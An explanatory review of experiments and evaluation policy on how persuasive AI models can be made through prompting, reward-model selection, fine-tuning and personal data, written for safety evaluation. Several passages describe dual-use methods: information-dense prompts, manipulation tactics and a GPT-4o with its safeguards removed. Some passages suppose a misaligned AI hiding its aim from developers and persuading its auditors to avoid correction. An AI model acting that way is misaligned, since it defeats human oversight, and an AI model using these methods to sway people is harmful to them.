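# Estimating how persuasive an AI system can be made: prompting, fine-tuning, message selection and personal data

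## What a persuasion ceiling is, and what ordinary studies measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can discuss almost any political or moral question at length, and people's opinions often change somewhat during such a discussion. Psychologists, political scientists and AI safety researchers measure the size of that change in experiments. The public usually hears their results as a single figure for how many points a chatbot moved opinion.

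An ordinary study measures how persuasive one model is under one set of instructions with one group of people. A campaign or government determined to change minds could also try many instructions, train the model further, have it draft several replies and send only the best one, or give it facts about each person it talks to. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues an aim its developers did not intend, might do some of this by itself. To judge the danger, we need to know how much more persuasive these methods would make the model. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to show the most it can do at a task. The *elicited ceiling* is the largest persuasive effect they reach with stated methods, a stated budget and a stated setting.

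### The basic experiment

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, for instance that the government should build more social housing, on a scale from 0 to 100. The survey software then assigns each person at random either to a treatment group, whose members discuss the statement with a chatbot, or to a control group, whose members do not. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups at the end:

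> persuasive effect = average final opinion (treatment group) − average final opinion (control group)

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the treatment group finishes at 61 and the control group at 52. The effect is 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points (pp). The treatment group rose 11 points, but the control group rose 2 without the conversation, because people shift a little when a survey makes them think about a question twice. The subtraction works because participants are assigned at random, so with enough participants the two groups differ on average only in whether they had the conversation.

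The first rating makes the estimate more precise. Opinions vary a great deal from person to person, and most of that variation exists before anyone talks to a chatbot. Researchers therefore usually fit a regression:

> final opinion = a + b × treated + c × first opinion + error

Here *treated* is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for those in the control group. The coefficient b is the persuasive effect, and the term in c removes the initial differences.

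A percentage point here is one point on the agreement scale, not a share of the population. An average effect of 9 pp could mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that one person in ten moved 90 points and the rest didn't move. In studies that ask only whether people support or oppose a proposal, a percentage point does represent one person in a hundred.

### The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues

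*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the most detailed set of such experiments. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and from several universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three studies with adults in the UK, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. The total is 76,977, but some people took part more than once, and the recruitment platform, Prolific, recorded 42,357 separate accounts.

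The first study compared models of different sizes and collected conversations that the team later used for training. The second tested that training, and the third addressed the remaining questions using only commercial models. Across the three studies, participants talked with 19 models, from a tiny open one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the most advanced systems. The models argued for 707 positions on British politics, balanced between left and right. The team chose the first ten positions for their moderate public support, because a person who already agrees at 95 out of 100 has almost no room to move up.

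Each participant answered three questions about one position on the 0–100 scale, wrote a few lines explaining the answer, had a conversation of 2 to 10 turns with an AI model, and then answered the same three questions again. Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns, but conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. Random assignment determined which model a participant talked to, whether that model had extra training in persuasion, whether it had personal data to use, and which of eight prompts (written instructions) it followed. One prompt simply instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could, and another instructed it to use facts and evidence. The other six used techniques from research on political persuasion, such as storytelling or listening to the other person's views before arguing.

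All eight prompts told the model to persuade the participant of a position the researchers had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues use "base" for models without persuasion training, but these models were also given this instruction, so they differ from a chatbot as the public finds it. The average effect of 9.4 pp therefore does not measure what a chatbot does when nobody asks it to persuade.

Two features of the design could have distorted the effects. First, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after the random assignment, which would make the averages too high if the least persuadable people left. The main results held when the team repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion. Second, participants were paid volunteers, so the study measured effects only on people who have the conversation. This is harder to correct for because,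 as AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* acknowledges, nobody knows how many people would sit through a long, fact-heavy political conversation with a chatbot outside a survey.

### Four different quantities

It is common to speak of "how persuasive AI is" as if that were one quantity. There are at least four.

- *Default behaviour* is what a model does as released, with no instruction, training or tools aimed at persuasion.
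- The effect of a plain instruction is what happens when someone tells the same model to persuade and does nothing more.
- *Typical performance* is the average effect over whatever conditions a study happened to test.
- The elicited ceiling is the effect of the best combination that researchers could find.

A model's default behaviour is evidence of its *propensity* to persuade (how often it does so unasked), while its elicited ceiling is evidence of its *capability* (how persuasive it can be when someone sets it up to persuade). A model could have high capability and almost no propensity, and a safety case that relied on low propensity would then fail as soon as someone who wanted to misuse the model got access to it.

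The evidence on default behaviour is mixed. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism has "not gone far enough" (0) or has "gone too far" (10). Some then talked aloud about it for up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been retired, while the control group recorded a short statement of their views. In one arm, the model had the topic and an instruction to keep the dialogue going, but no position to defend. Participants in that arm ended up 0.37 points closer to "not far enough" than the control group (p = .011), or roughly 3.7 pp on a 0–100 scale. Reflection alone does not explain the shift, since the control group also had to put their views into words. Flattery does not seem to explain it either. The model flattered users or avoided challenging them in 98% of these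 conversations, but such behaviour was not associated with opinion change across the experiment.

That evidence covers only one model and one topic, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found no comparable effect. In its experiment, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. The researchers picked models whose answers on a topic leaned conservative or liberal and, in the default conditions, told them only to stay on topic and behave naturally. These models moved participants towards their own side by an estimated −0.2 percentage points, which is effectively zero. Explicitly instructing a model to argue a side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

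A small default influence, on topics where a model leans clearly one way, fits both findings. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only support or opposition, and a shift of three or four points on a fine scale will seldom move someone from one to the other. Their conversations were also much shorter. Their confidence interval excluded the smallest effect they had preregistered as meaningful, but that threshold was not tiny. To reach it, the odds of taking the conservative side would have had to be about 1.56 times as high after a chat with a conservative-leaning model as after a chat with a liberal-leaning one. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a further experiment, in which chatbot summaries of historical events also influenced readers' social and political opinions, though they were not written to persuade.

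A third experiment shows how easily a default effect can look larger than it is. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six leading models, most of them about policy proposals and a control group about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On questions of US politics, people's answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale. This doesn't show that a chatbot without instructions persuades as well as one that is trying to, even though multiplying 0.94 by ten gives 9.4, the average effect in Hackenburg and colleagues. The 0.94 is the average distance between each person's two answers, regardless of direction. If one participant moves up by 10 points and another moves down by 10, the average distance is 10 and the persuasive effect is zero. The figure also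 includes the movement that occurs when people answer a question twice. Hewitt and colleagues call the shifts modest beside those in research that instructs models to persuade.

### What an average over studies yields

Typical performance depends on the study as much as on the models. The 9.4 pp average in Hackenburg and colleagues combines results from models of very unequal strength, from a small open model to GPT-4.5. It also combines prompts that worked well with a few that did worse than the plain instruction, such as the one based on moral reframing. Leaving out the weak prompts would have raised the average without making any model more persuasive.

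Pooling very different studies makes the problem worse. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched the literature up to May 2025 and found 7 studies that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate effects. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled result was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 0–100 scale where individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a difference of half a point.

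Hölbling and colleagues found that, on average, the AI systems and the people in those seven studies were about equally persuasive. This doesn't show that AI fails to persuade, because they compared AI with human persuaders, not with a control group that nobody tried to persuade. If a human writer and a chatbot each move opinion by 8 pp, g is zero even though both have persuaded.

Those systems were also far from anyone's best effort. Seven of the 12 effects came from a single written message rather than a conversation, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search closed. Only one effect involved a model with personal information about its audience. The I² statistic was 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences and the rest reflected chance. The model, the form of the conversation and the subject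 area together accounted for 82% of the variance between studies, though that figure is uncertain with only 12 data points. The pooled value is therefore an average of quite different results, and an adversary who could choose the conditions would have reason to pick those with larger effects.

### The elicitation gap

Write E(c) for the persuasive effect in condition c, where a condition is a particular model with a particular prompt, training and so on. If K is the set of conditions that researchers tried, the elicited ceiling is

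> elicited ceiling = the largest E(c) for c in K

Adding a condition to K can raise this maximum but never lower it. The elicited ceiling is a lower bound on the true maximum, which covers every condition anyone could devise. Sampling error complicates this, because the highest of many noisy averages tends to be high partly by luck. A careful team therefore measures the winning condition on data it did not use to pick the winner.

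The definition of a persuasion ceiling also includes the setting, because the ceiling for people who disagree with a position differs from the ceiling for everyone. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 15.2 percentage points among participants who disagreed at the start and 9.4 among all participants, with the same kinds of models and prompts.

The *elicitation gap* is then the amount by which the ceiling exceeds some simpler way of using the model:

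> elicitation gap = elicited ceiling − effect in a stated comparison condition

The comparison needs to be stated because the size of the gap depends on which result the ceiling is compared with. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 percentage points for the most persuasive combinations they tested. The gaps between that estimate and their other results are listed below.

| Comparison condition | Effect | Elicitation gap | Gap as a share of the comparison effect |
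|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to persuade | 8.3 pp | 7.6 pp | 91% |
| Average over the conditions tested | 9.4 pp | 6.5 pp | 69% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 10.6 pp | 5.3 pp | 50% |
| Default behaviour | not measured | unknown | unknown |

The differences are approximate because the figures for the two instructions draw on all the conversations, while the ceiling leaves out a part of the first study that used other issues. Even so, a writer could truthfully report that effort raises a model's persuasiveness by half or nearly doubles it, depending on which row of the table they use.

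The missing row may have the largest gap. If default behaviour does not shift opinion, as Aldahoul and colleagues found for their four topics, the gap equals the whole ceiling. If a model leans to one side by default, the gap also depends on which side the persuader is on. Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling is 15.9 pp in both directions and that the model by default shifts opinion 3.7 pp towards one side, as GPT-4o did on feminism. A persuader on that side would gain 12.2 pp over default behaviour, while one on the other side would start from −3.7 pp and gain 19.6 pp.

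## Deciding whose ceiling to estimate

No test can reach a model's true maximum, so testers estimate what a particular actor could achieve with a given level of access to the model and a given amount of money, data and time. If K(a) is the set of conditions that actor *a* could bring about, then

> elicited ceiling for actor a = the largest E(c) that testers find for c in K(a)

We can't always rank two actors by their options, because each may have options the other lacks. A campaign that rents a leading commercial model usually can't retrain it as it likes. A group with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can retrain it freely but may start from a weaker model. Only experiments can show which has the higher ceiling.

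### Three human actors

| Actor | Methods within reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a public chatbot | Instructions, choice of chatbot, own knowledge of the target | Own time, the chatbot's safeguards, almost no feedback |
| Campaign or firm with a paid interface | The same, plus automated conversations, personal data at scale, a reward model, and fine-tuning where the provider sells it | The provider's rules and monitoring |
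| Well-funded group with open weights | All of these, plus any form of training, including training that removes refusals | Engineers, computing power, training data |

A person with a chatbot can rewrite the instructions, ask for several drafts and send the one that seems best. They have no good way of checking that choice, because ten conversations are far too few to tell a method with an 8-point effect from one with a 10-point effect. But they may know their target well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that their experiments paired strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Experiments with strangers may therefore underestimate this person's influence on friends and family.

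With a paid interface, a campaign can run thousands of conversations at once without anyone relaying messages. Instructions alone may make those conversations quite persuasive. In the first two experiments of the 2026 study, commercial models that followed an instruction to supply information moved opinion by 13.9 pp on average, compared with a chat about a non-political subject. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 15.9 pp ceiling from the 2025 experiments, because professional-level debaters had picked the ten issues as ones they could argue well.

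The campaign can also add a reward model, which predicts which of several draft replies will be most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one in 2025 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and used it to choose among replies from commercial models whose weights they could not access. They could not fine-tune many of those models directly. The provider can monitor the campaign's traffic and close its account.

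No provider can cut off a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The group may not need much hardware either, because in the 2025 experiments a reward model made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Much of the group's expense comes from the conversations used to train the reward model.

### What the conversations would cost

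That reward model learned from 56,283 conversations, and conversations in the experiments averaged about nine minutes. The hourly rate here comes from the 2026 study, which paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour:

> 56,283 conversations × 9 minutes ≈ 8,442 hours
>
> 8,442 hours × £12 per hour ≈ £101,000

This estimate covers only participants' pay for the time they spent talking. If the questions before and after the conversation brought each session to 15 minutes, the pay would come to about £169,000. Platform fees, computing and staff would add to that.

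Few individuals could spend £101,000 on changing minds, but a national campaign could. The 2026 study paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, so the same sum would buy about 720 hours of their work. Anyone who obtained existing data would pay less. This is partly why AISI does not share most of its transcripts, which could be used with the measured changes in opinion to train persuasion models.

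### A system that learns from its own conversations

A misaligned system would face different limits. It would need no staff, because many copies of a model can talk at the same time. According to the 2026 study, a shortage of human workers has historically limited disinformation, targeted influence campaigns and scams.

Feedback would also be more plentiful. A service with one million conversations a day would pass 56,283 in about 81 minutes. But those conversations would be less informative than the experimental ones, because users don't rate their opinions before and after. The system would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether someone says they agree or later acts on the advice. It would also need a way to keep what it learned, for instance a memory shared between conversations or influence over the data used to train it.

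The value of patience is harder to estimate. A campaign has to finish by election day, while a system could return to the same person for months. This could matter because the effects fade. Among people the 2026 team surveyed again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it remains an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

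The system would still need to reach people through platforms that verify accounts, and to hold their attention. Participants in the 2026 study talked for a median of 14 minutes, but they were paid. The system would also have to hide its aim from its developers. The most effective known instruction for changing opinions produces conversations full of one-sided factual claims, a pattern that someone reading the logs could notice. A hidden persuader's ceiling is therefore probably lower than that of an open one using the same model.

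However, an AI system might not need a large audience. To avoid correction, it could focus on persuading the few people who audit it, who talk to it as part of their job. An average over thousands of survey volunteers is weak evidence of how persuasive it could be to those auditors.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that match this difference. In "human-bounding" elicitation, testers stand in for a person who prompts or modifies the model. In "generalization-bounding" elicitation, they estimate how dangerously the model itself might behave in real-world situations that the tests did not include. The first kind suits the three human actors and the second suits the misaligned system, so a good estimate for a campaign does not necessarily cover a misaligned model.

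### How hard evaluators must try

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the most detailed official wording. It is a voluntary code written for companies with the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting describe the Code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act and say they expected it to concern about 5 to 15 providers.

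Harmful manipulation is one of four risks the Code specifies for signatories to identify and assess. The term covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Signatories to the Code commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the model's expected use, for example by giving it the same tools that customers will. The Code's glossary goes somewhat further, defining elicitation as work towards measuring the full range of what "can likely be attained", without limiting this to any particular actor.

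For attacks on a company's security, the Code describes an adversary comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Its entry on harmful manipulation does not profile the persuader this way and gives no staff or budget. A persuader with €1 million could pay for the reward model's conversations several times over, so a company that tests only a few prompts would try far less than such an actor could.

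The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. That looks short for persuasion. The three 2025 studies took more than five months, partly because the second depended on conversations from the first.

Guidance from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, deals more with procedure. METR (2024) designed its elicitation guidelines for autonomous tasks, such as those involving software tools, but intended them to work in principle for any capability. They aim to measure what is "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which here includes better prompts and tools as well as training. Testers improve the model's performance on a set of practice tasks, sort its remaining failures into three kinds and then run a separate final test:

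- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix and shows little about ability. Refusing on ethical grounds is an example. Testers fix such failures even in the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Testers try to reduce these on the practice tasks and let any that appear in the final test stand.
- A *tradeoff* has a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. Testers may treat it either way, provided they made a reasonable attempt on the practice tasks.

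In a persuasion test, a refusal to argue for the assigned position would be a spurious failure, while a weak argument would usually be a real one. One of METR's remedies, counting a spurious failure as a success, doesn't work when the result is measured in points on an opinion scale. Testers would have to fix the refusal and repeat the conversation with a new participant.

At the end, evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published them.

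AISI's persuasion research used two levels of effort. The 2025 experiments included an estimate of the ceiling. The 2026 experiments tested whether AI could beat expert humans, and for opinion change AISI gave commercial models the best prompt from the earlier work. That was enough to answer the question, but the 13.9 pp result for opinion change is not an estimate of what those newer models could do with every method.

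The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practice of eight AI companies with the Code's requirement. Its examples include flexible computing limits in cyberattack tests and scores over five attempts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons tests. Repeated attempts are easy when a computer can reset the task, but a persuasion test needs a new participant each time because the previous one has already heard the argument.

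### Matching realistic actors or going beyond them

Evaluators disagree about how much more effort they should put in than a realistic actor would. Redwood Research argues for matching the actor, since testing for human misuse is mainly a matter of comparing the evaluators' labour and skill with the attackers'. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably exceeds anything lone terrorists could assemble, so the team's best result is a reasonable upper bound on what the terrorists could achieve. More effort would raise the number, but the result wouldn't correspond to any threat the evaluators had in mind.

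Overestimates can also lead a company to restrict a useful model for no good reason. In its example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) tries to avoid being "overly conservative", and it warns in the accompanying guide that testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

Cost is another reason, because persuasion studies pay their participants. The 2026 study aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders. Paying participants £12 an hour for 14-minute conversations would cost about £2,800 for a condition of that size, and £140,000 for fifty conditions. Testers who train the model also create a more persuasive system and a dataset that somebody could steal.

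The same arithmetic can also justify going further. A campaign can try fifty messages on voters it was going to contact anyway, so it may be able to test more than evaluators who pay every participant. Methods also improve after the test. Redwood Research concedes that no team can stand in for the entire machine learning research community, and recommends repeating the evaluation as methods advance. That works if the model stays on secure servers where the developer can respond, but the developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

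Outside evaluators may also suspect that a developer has tuned a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of its ability. METR points out that active elicitation makes such tuning harder.

For a model on a company's servers, matching the strongest plausible actor and testing again later seems defensible, especially with a safety margin like the one METR (2025) includes in an example safety framework. The case for going further is much stronger before an open-weight release, because the estimate has to hold against methods that don't exist yet. It is also stronger for misaligned systems, because their resources can't be estimated from a campaign budget.

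### Choices to fix before testing

Testers need to decide whose ceiling they are estimating, and set a budget that covers participants and staff time as well as computing, before they recruit anyone. Otherwise they can stop when the result looks reassuring, or continue until it looks alarming.

Evaluators also need to name the exact model version. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were equal in size. That difference is more than a third of the average effect, so a result reported only for "GPT-4o" would have been ambiguous.

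Whether to test with safeguards on or off depends on whose ceiling is being estimated. The Code calls for evaluation teams to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which suits an estimate of capability. Someone using a public chatbot faces its safeguards, so estimating their ceiling requires a test with safeguards on. Comparing the two results shows how much protection the safeguards provide.

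The population should resemble the people the actor wants to persuade. Paid volunteers are a fair substitute for some voters, but a poor one for officials or for the staff who oversee an AI system.

Finally, testers must choose which outcome to measure, because the best method for changing opinions may not be the best for changing behaviour. When the 2026 team studied charitable giving instead of opinions, they replaced the general instruction to supply information with one about what a donation achieves. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a non-political chat. Earlier research had found that effects on opinions and on actions can be uncorrelated, so a ceiling estimated for one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

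## Instructing the model to persuade

The easiest way to make a model more persuasive is to change its instructions. A prompt of a few sentences takes almost no effort to write and doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so anyone with a public chatbot can try it.

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned their eight prompts at random in the 2025 experiments, so differences in participants' final opinions show how much the choice of instruction matters.

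### Eight strategies and their ranking

The table compares each strategy with the plain instruction to persuade, averaged over the three studies. The last column gives the number of fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third study.

| Strategy | What the model does | Effect compared with the plain instruction | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Presents many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 pp | 21.8 |
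| Free choice | Reads descriptions of the other strategies and uses any or none | +1.37 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combines rhetorical techniques found in UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 pp | 12.8 |
| Norms | Shows that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree | +0.04 pp | 12.0 |
| Plain instruction | Persuades in whatever way it likes | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Uses personal experiences and narratives | −0.02 pp | 6.9 |
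| Moral reframing | Ties the position to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draws out the listener's views at length before arguing | −1.53 pp | 2.4 |

Asking for facts made the models 27% more persuasive than the plain instruction (10.60 percentage points against 8.34). The differences in the table have standard errors of about 0.23 points, so norms and storytelling did about as well as the plain instruction, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse.

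The models that were free to choose a strategy had a description of the information strategy and could have followed it throughout. They made a little over half as many claims as the models told to use it, and gained about 0.9 points less. Anyone estimating a ceiling on persuasion therefore can't assume that a model given a general instruction to persuade will find its own best method.

Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning, and its poor results here don't mean that it fails when people use it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that listening and storytelling may work less well for an AI because people see it as less empathic. The limit of ten turns per conversation may also have contributed, since a model that spends several turns asking questions has fewer left for arguments. It is less likely that the models failed to follow their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the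 conversations and found that models mostly used their assigned strategy, though the team advises caution about one AI grading another.

The ranking of prompts also changed between experiments. In the first round of conversations, which covered ten issues and included many small models, the debate prompt came first with a gain of 1.97 points and the information prompt second with 1.41. That gap is small enough to be chance, and the information prompt led in every later round. The choice of model made a larger difference. In the third study, the information prompt beat the average of the other seven prompts by 5.0 points with GPT-4.5, but by only 1.9 points with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Testing the prompts only on GPT-4o would have underestimated the information prompt's advantage with GPT-4.5.

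### Do more facts cause more persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues explain these results by *information density*, the total number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts.

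The team also extended the analysis from prompts to every combination of model, training, prompt and personal data. They used a statistical model to predict how many claims the AI would make in each combination, then checked how much of the variation in opinion change between combinations this number accounted for. It accounted for 44% overall, and 75% among models that had received their general training from commercial developers.

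This is strong evidence that facts and persuasion are correlated. But the researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, so we can infer that the information prompt raised both the number of claims and persuasion. To conclude that the claims caused the persuasion, we would have to assume that the prompt affected persuasion only through the claims. The prompt might also have made the model sound more confident or choose more relevant arguments.

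If each claim had a fixed effect, the gain per claim should be about the same everywhere. It can be calculated by comparing the information prompt with the plain instruction in two rounds of the experiments:

> first study, second round: 2.65 pp ÷ 6.4 extra claims ≈ 0.41 pp per claim
>
> third study: 2.81 pp ÷ 17.5 extra claims ≈ 0.16 pp per claim

Models in the third study made almost three times as many extra claims for nearly the same gain in persuasion. Later claims may add less than earlier ones, although the two rounds also used different models.

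The theory explains the norms prompt less well. In the third study, this prompt produced 7.6 more claims per conversation than the plain instruction. At 0.30 pp per claim, that should have made it about 2.3 pp more persuasive, but it was 0.9 pp less persuasive. The debate prompt produced nearly the same number of claims as the norms prompt and moved opinion about 2 pp further. Perhaps many of the claims under the norms prompt described how many people hold a view, which gave participants little reason to hold it themselves.

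Similarly, with the information prompt, Grok-3 made more claims per conversation than GPT-4.5 (35 against 22) but moved opinion less (11.8 pp against 15.5 pp). Participants also rated Grok-3 lower on whether they had learned a lot (75 out of 100 against 79). Across the eight prompts, this rating tracked persuasion at least as closely as the number of claims did, with a correlation of 0.90. The number of claims may therefore be a rough measure of something else, such as how much relevant new material a person takes in.

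In their 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive, so the pattern isn't unique to AI. They give three possible explanations but say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little persuasion. More claims might raise the chance that a person encounters the one argument that suits them. Or people might take the number of arguments itself as a sign of a strong case.

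These explanations suggest different ways to increase how persuasive a model can be. If people respond mainly to the number of arguments, adding weak ones could help. If they respond to one well-suited argument, a model that could identify it in advance would need far fewer facts.

An experiment that varied the facts directly could settle more, but changing only the facts is difficult. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that aim to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, included one condition in which the AI had to avoid facts and another in which it had to rely on them. As intended, the AI made about 7 claims per conversation in the first condition and 33 in the second. But the length also differed, at 829 words against 1,340, and the prompt that excluded facts also excluded reasoning and alternative explanations. A third condition, which asked for concise messages, produced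 about 26 claims in fewer than 829 words. Instructions can therefore separate the number of claims from the number of words, which a test of the mechanism would need to do.

When estimating how persuasive a model can be made, how much a prompt increases persuasion matters more than the reason it does. Asking these models for facts made them more persuasive, but it also made their claims less accurate. The evidence doesn't support assuming that a prompt is more persuasive just because it produces more claims.

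### Telling a model to manipulate

All eight strategies are forms of argument that a campaigner might use openly. Someone less scrupulous could tell the model to frighten people or make them feel guilty. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested such instructions on its model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

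Participants gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale, for instance on whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. About a third then read "flip cards" with one-sided arguments. The others talked for at least five turns with an AI that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In the "explicit steering" condition, the AI was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit" condition, it was instead instructed not to deceive participants or invent information.

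A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and maligning other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% when the persuading model had only the hidden goal. These rates are approximate because the judging model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult cases. Still, errors would have to differ greatly between the two conditions to produce a gap this large.

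The effect on people differed much less. The table gives the share of participants whose opinion changed in the intended direction. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the AI's side and moved at least halfway from their first answer to the AI's end of the scale. "Flipped" covers people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with hidden goal only | AI with instructions to manipulate |
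|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The two AI conditions differed significantly on one finance measure (strengthened) and both health measures, but not on either policy measure or any of the six measures of behaviour. About 40% of participants agreed to sign a petition on the AI's side when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 39% when it had only the goal. About 15% agreed to donate money in each condition.

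The policy results give the clearest comparison, because Akbulut and colleagues counted the tactics only for policy. The AI used manipulative tactics more than three times as often but changed at most a few more minds. Sampling error is about 5 or 6 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate advantage for manipulation, though it does rule out one anywhere near as large as the difference in tactics.

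The health results are harder to interpret because part of the gap reflects an unusually weak comparison. The AI with only a hidden goal did worse than the flip cards at strengthening opinions, and participants rated it less knowledgeable than the version instructed to manipulate (2.8 against 3.3 out of 5). Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made its conversations less engaging. If so, the explicit instructions may have helped by getting the model to talk more freely, and the tactics themselves may have added little.

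Some tactics may backfire. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. These are correlations, and a model might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. But they are a reason not to assume that the most manipulative-looking prompt is the most persuasive. Prompts can change a model's behavior a lot while changing its persuasiveness only a little, so testers have to measure opinions as well as read transcripts.

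### Standard models and models without safeguards

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model that can't refuse is more persuasive. They used conspiracy theories, where refusals seem especially likely. American participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI that was allowed to lie then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again.

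The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o further trained to remove nearly all its safeguards. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points. In the second experiment, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points. The estimated difference was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 3.9, so the experiments do not show that removing safeguards made the model more persuasive. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, which makes the comparison weaker than one within a single experiment. The figures are also changes in belief from before to after the conversation, with no control group, but earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated.

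The difference was probably small because there were hardly any refusals to remove: both versions argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations.

Other models have much stronger safeguards. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models similar instructions, with these results:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points |
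| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, whatever its instructions. Its result therefore mostly reflects its safeguards and is a poor guide to how persuasive it would be without them. To estimate that, a tester would have to get past the safeguards, which the study didn't try to do. Testing only the standard version of GPT-4o would have lowered the estimate by about a couple of points, but testing only the standard version of GPT-5.2 could miss nearly all of its ability to promote conspiracy theories.

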